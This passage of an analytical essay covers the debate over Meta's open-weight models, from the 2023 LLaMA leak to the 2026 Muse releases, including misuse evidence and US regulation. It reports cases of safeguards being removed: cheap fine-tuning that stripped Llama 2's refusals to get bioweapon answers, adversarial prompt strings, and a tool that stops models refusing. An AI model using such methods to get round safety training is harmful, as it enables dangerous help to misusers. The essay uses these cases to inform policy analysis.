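The answer to question 3 also has a flaw, because users who didn't want refusals could download the base model. The chat version protected people who wanted a well-behaved assistant but did much less to stop someone with bad intentions. Two months later, that became the subject of an argument in the Senate.

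### The forum of September 13, 2023

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited technology executives, researchers and advocates to a mostly closed meeting about AI regulation. Zuckerberg set out Meta's position on open source in his prepared statement, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). "We're not zealots about this," he wrote, adding that Meta didn't open source everything and thought closed models were good too.

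He gave some of the same reasons as in June, including that outside scrutiny makes software safer and that openness spreads opportunity beyond a few companies. But he now put American leadership first. He said that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and that it was better for American companies to set the standard because they could work with their own government. He also pointed to the safeguards in Llama 2, including extra filters from cloud providers on the systems that "most people will actually use". He repeated that Meta would reconsider if its systems came close to superintelligence.

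Tristan Harris, co-founder of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, challenged the argument about safeguards. According to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald, he said his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The report attributed its account of the exchange to two anonymous people, and Meta declined to comment.

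A second account, *Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI*, cites a person familiar with the forum and two senators who were present. It identifies the weapon as anthrax but describes a different method, saying that Harris's engineers got the answer "after some prompting". The difference matters because prompting can also get forbidden answers from closed models, while retraining a model requires its weights or a fine-tuning service.

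Zuckerberg didn't dispute that the safeguards had been removed cheaply. His claim was about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. The lost safeguards mattered little if the model only repeated what a search engine would find. But a model can also collect scattered facts, explain them to a beginner and answer follow-up questions, and a search engine of 2023 did much less of that. Judging who was right would have required comparing people using Llama 2 with people using only the internet. Neither account mentions such a test, or says whether an expert had checked the instructions.

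In his statement, Zuckerberg offered the safeguards as a reason to trust open release, but in the exchange he suggested that it didn't matter much if someone removed them.

### From Llama to Muse

Over the next year Meta became more committed to openness. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Zuckerberg called the first frontier-level open source model. He explained his reasons in an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta could no longer argue that its open models were far from the frontier.

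Instead, he argued that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. He also argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. Meta's own weights had leaked by a far simpler route. The theft argument supports open release only if closed developers can't protect their files, and it could equally be a reason for them to improve their security.

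Meta's tone changed in 2025. It released Llama 4 in April to a poor reception, and that summer Zuckerberg set up a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence. Quartz noted that his memo about superintelligence, written a year after the essay, did not mention open source. Quartz also cited a New York Times report that Meta executives had discussed pulling back from Llama. At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote in another essay that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

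On a call with investors the same day, he denied that his thinking had changed much, and said he expected Meta to keep releasing leading open models. But he added that some models were now too large for most people to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He had held the reservation about superintelligence since 2023. His worry about helping competitors was a different kind of reason, and it fits the commercial logic LeCun had described. Openness was useful to Meta while it was trying to catch up, but would become less useful if it took the lead.

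In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a new model family, Muse. On August 10 it released Muse Glimmer, which anyone may download. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes its licence as a "permissive" open source one. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest LLaMA of 2023. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters take up about 15 GB, which helps explain how the model can run on a personal computer.

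Zuckerberg published a new essay with the release. He warned that everyone else would be worse off if a few people, companies or governments, or AI itself, controlled superintelligence, and he wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed". Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that he also called for lower American barriers to open models, to compete better with Chinese rivals, and that Meta planned to launch more open models soon. In 2023 he had said that approaching superintelligence would be a reason to reconsider openness, but he now cited superintelligence as a reason for it.

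He also defended distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. Chan quoted him as wanting to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The Llama 2 licence had forbidden other developers to distil Meta's own model, but Meta relaxed this restriction in 2024.

However, Glimmer does little to address the worry about concentrated power, which concerns the most capable models. For the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, Chan reported only that Meta would give developers "a way" to access it, which could mean an API or a download. Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*, mentioned a release of weights alongside the launch of Glimmer, but the August reports confirm only that Glimmer is open.

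Meta released the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, by early September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company would not say whether it would publish the weights. She added that the European Union's AI Act exempts open source models from some of its rules, but that this exemption does not cover frontier models. Meta would therefore gain less legal advantage from opening a frontier model than a small one like Glimmer.

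## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

In the week of the senators' letter, VentureBeat asked researchers, executives and a policy analyst about it, and most of them sided with Meta. Like the senators, they made claims about what LLaMA would change. Three and a half years later, there is evidence about many of those claims.

### Whether the release did harm

The senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA, as quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped create a widely used anti-spam system before co-founding Together, disagreed. Together is the company behind RedPajama, an open project that rebuilt LLaMA's training data. Prakash told VentureBeat that spammers wouldn't use language models because they had "significantly cheaper ways" to write messages. He also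 pointed out that people write malicious programs in ordinary programming languages, and nobody restricts those languages.

Prakash was probably right about bulk spam, where one text goes to millions of people. Targeted fraud is different because a better letter can bring in enough extra money to cover its higher cost. Suppose a model adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each message and a successful fraud earns $500. The model pays for itself if it brings in one extra victim per 500,000 messages. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the work of gathering facts about each victim.

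There is little evidence that criminals used LLaMA this way. The security firm SlashNext reported that WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals in July 2023 for writing phishing emails, ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. So at least some criminals were willing to use open models but didn't need Meta's. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that criminals didn't use LLaMA, though, because nobody else can see what a fraudster runs on a private computer.

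The best-documented unwelcome use is military. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) described ChatBIT, a chatbot intended to gather intelligence and inform operational decisions. Six Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues to build it.

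Accounts differ on which Llama model ChatBIT's makers used. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, five months too early. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a brief on the same Reuters story, identifies the model only as "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung (2024) also named Llama 2 in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, but cited the original LLaMA paper and a training corpus of one trillion tokens. That figure fits the first LLaMA, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. ChatBIT's makers therefore probably used the model that leaked, but they may not have needed the leak, because some of them worked at civilian universities that could have applied to Meta for access.

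ChatBIT doesn't seem to have been very capable. Its makers reported that it beat Vicuna, another chatbot built on LLaMA, on scores for how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. Cheung wrote that Vicuna allegedly achieved about 90% of GPT-4's performance, but Vicuna's developers had claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. In one demonstration, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but a search engine could have done the same. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

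Joelle Pineau, who helped lead Meta's AI research, called the 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. This comparison is misleading because Meta had already done the expensive training. Stanford's Alpaca team had needed only 52,000 examples to turn LLaMA into a usable chatbot.

Cheung also found Chinese work on Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. Engineers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used it in a radar jamming simulation and raised their strategy's reward score by roughly 25 to 31 percent.

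None of these cases measures marginal risk. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on the misuse of open models, from phishing to biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish that risk.

By 2026 there was better evidence on hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, published a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and no provider monitors an attacker who runs the model privately. For that attacker, the relevant comparison is with other open models, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier.

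In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which another open model, GLM 5.3, attacked Firefox. The browser's developers had published security fixes but not yet shipped them to users, and the model turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases. These results concern models far stronger than LLaMA, so they can't show that Meta did harm in 2023, but they support the warning Bengio and Amodei gave the senators about where open models were heading.

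The gains from LLaMA's spread are easier to document. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which let LLaMA run on a laptop. University groups built Alpaca and Vicuna, as ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* noted. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna's weights to search for strings of text that made it comply with harmful requests, and found that the same strings often worked on closed models too. They needed the weights to calculate how each change to the prompt would affect the answer. This partly answers the senators' question about why researchers needed full access, though a sandbox that allowed such calculations would also have worked.

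Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, gives the example of East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal and an API wouldn't work. But the model they use is small enough to fit on the phone, and Amodei had told the senators that he saw room for small open models.

LLaMA's documented benefits are larger than its documented harms, but the balance is less certain than the record suggests because people publish good uses and hide bad ones.

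### Whether a released model can be made safe or withdrawn

Meta gave Llama 2's chat versions the safety training that LLaMA had lacked. But as Hedlin (2026) pointed out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, users can often easily remove the safeguards from open weights. Training a model to refuse requests mostly changes whether it answers, without removing the underlying information. A modest amount of further training can undo it. Tristan Harris told Zuckerberg that his team had done this for $800.

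Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on November 4, 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws.

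| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they took back only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 0.17.$$

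This is probably because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming. Moonshot still met its aim on this test, since the released version scored below DeepSeek's open model and the uncut version would have scored above it.

Filtering may work better for more specialised knowledge. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of a fairly small model. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text largely failed to teach it the subject again, but the model could still use dangerous information in its prompt.

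In a comment to the US Commerce Department, Meta (2024) wrote that it published safeguards such as Llama Guard, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, and that its licence prohibited a range of harmful uses. It also said it had sometimes held back tools because it considered the risks too high. A fraudster can ignore both the filter and the licence, so of these measures only withholding a tool works without the user's cooperation.

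The ChatBIT case illustrates how hard licences are to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized". But Meta had no obvious way to stop the researchers, and Cheung called such restrictions "paper tigers".

Meta has had more success against people who distribute altered models openly. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarises a Reddit post, a contractor for Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project in 2026. Heretic makes a program that stops language models from refusing requests. The project mocked the demand in a statement but removed its altered Llama models from every repository it controlled. It also set up a mirror in Germany and began working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one service.

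This account gives only the project's side and doesn't explain the legal basis for Meta's demand. As with the takedown notices of 2023, Meta could get copies removed from known repositories but couldn't remove private ones, and anyone with the program and the original weights could make new altered models.

### Whether others would have released similar weights

Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could misuse LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But he told VentureBeat that withholding LLaMA "wouldn't have made much difference" to the spread of language models. He cited Falcon-40B, which he considered even better than LLaMA. It came from the Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of the United Arab Emirates backs.

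The institute published Falcon-40B's weights in late May 2023, about twelve weeks after the LLaMA torrent appeared. It had started training the model in December 2022, before Meta announced LLaMA, so the Emirates would have had a similar model anyway. It is less clear whether the institute would have published the weights, since LLaMA had shown by May how much demand there was for open weights. The institute at first wanted royalties from larger commercial users but dropped this condition within days.

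Manning also overstated Falcon's quality. Meta's Llama 2 paper reports that Falcon-40B scored 55.4% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. Meta had an interest in that comparison, but the difference is large. The institute did not pass LLaMA on this test until it released Falcon-180B in September 2023. So Meta's release probably gave the public weights of this quality about six months sooner than it would otherwise have had them, or three months if Falcon-40B counts as comparable.

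Even that estimate assumes that LLaMA had no effect on other developers' plans. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of the most important open-weight models. The first from a company other than Meta is Mistral 7B, from September 2023, and Falcon is not listed. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta. If LLaMA encouraged others to publish their weights, we can't use their later releases to show that it made no difference.

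Manning's argument is much stronger today. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Kimi was still the best open model 29 days later, on December 3, 2026, so the gap was then 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

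Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Hedlin cited an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of the gap in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, separated benchmarks with public questions from those with secret questions.

| Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
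|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Hedlin | Hacking ability, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

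The longer gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones make open models look better than they are, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. Raschka also noted that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

Most of the capable open models are now Chinese, as Hedlin observed. If Meta or another American company withholds its weights, people can probably download a similar model within months. That delay can still be useful, because software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with open models. The Firefox study shows that companies also need to get those fixes to users quickly.

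### Who should decide

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" and said it carried an implied threat. He expected lawmakers to pressure companies that host or do business with open models, thereby "regulating open source without formally regulating open source". William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together, but he offered no evidence.

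The senators' letter did not lead Meta to close its models, and six weeks later the company released Llama 2 to a much wider public. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. To keep it, developers would have to test models before release and report incidents. The framework was only an outline, and did not explain how a licence would work once thousands of people had copies of a model. Manning had suggested that it is often better to regulate how people use a technology than who can get it.

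The Commerce Department examined open weights after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence was not enough either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to gather evidence on the risks, monitor them and prepare to act if they grew. This was closer to Meta's position than to the senators', but it left room for the kind of limits Bengio had proposed.

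Hawley and Blumenthal went further in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Publishing weights would count as deployment. The bill covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LLaMA took

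$$6 \times 65.2 \times 10^{9} \times 1.4 \times 10^{12} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23},$$

or about 180 times less. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would also have fallen below the threshold. The senators' own bill would therefore not have stopped the release that they had criticized.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption for open models, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it covers those made by American companies. In October the administration had still not published the framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described as a de facto licensing system whose coverage remained unclear. The review resembles the informal regulation Thierer feared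 much more closely than the letter did, except that it reportedly spares American open models.

Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). As of October 2026 there was no general ban on Chinese open models, but Zhou (2026) pointed to limits on government purchases in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Meyers (2026) questioned whether the government could implement a ban in *Where the Weight Lies*. Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include protections for free speech, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

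*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

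The effect on open weights would depend on whether lawmakers exempt them, as the White House reportedly did, and on when the regulator can act. Requiring approval before release could stop a company from publishing dangerous weights. An emergency order after release could shut down an API but not recall downloaded files. The SAFE AI Act would make such orders available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. An American approval rule would do little to stop Moonshot from publishing its next model in China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls could still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints.
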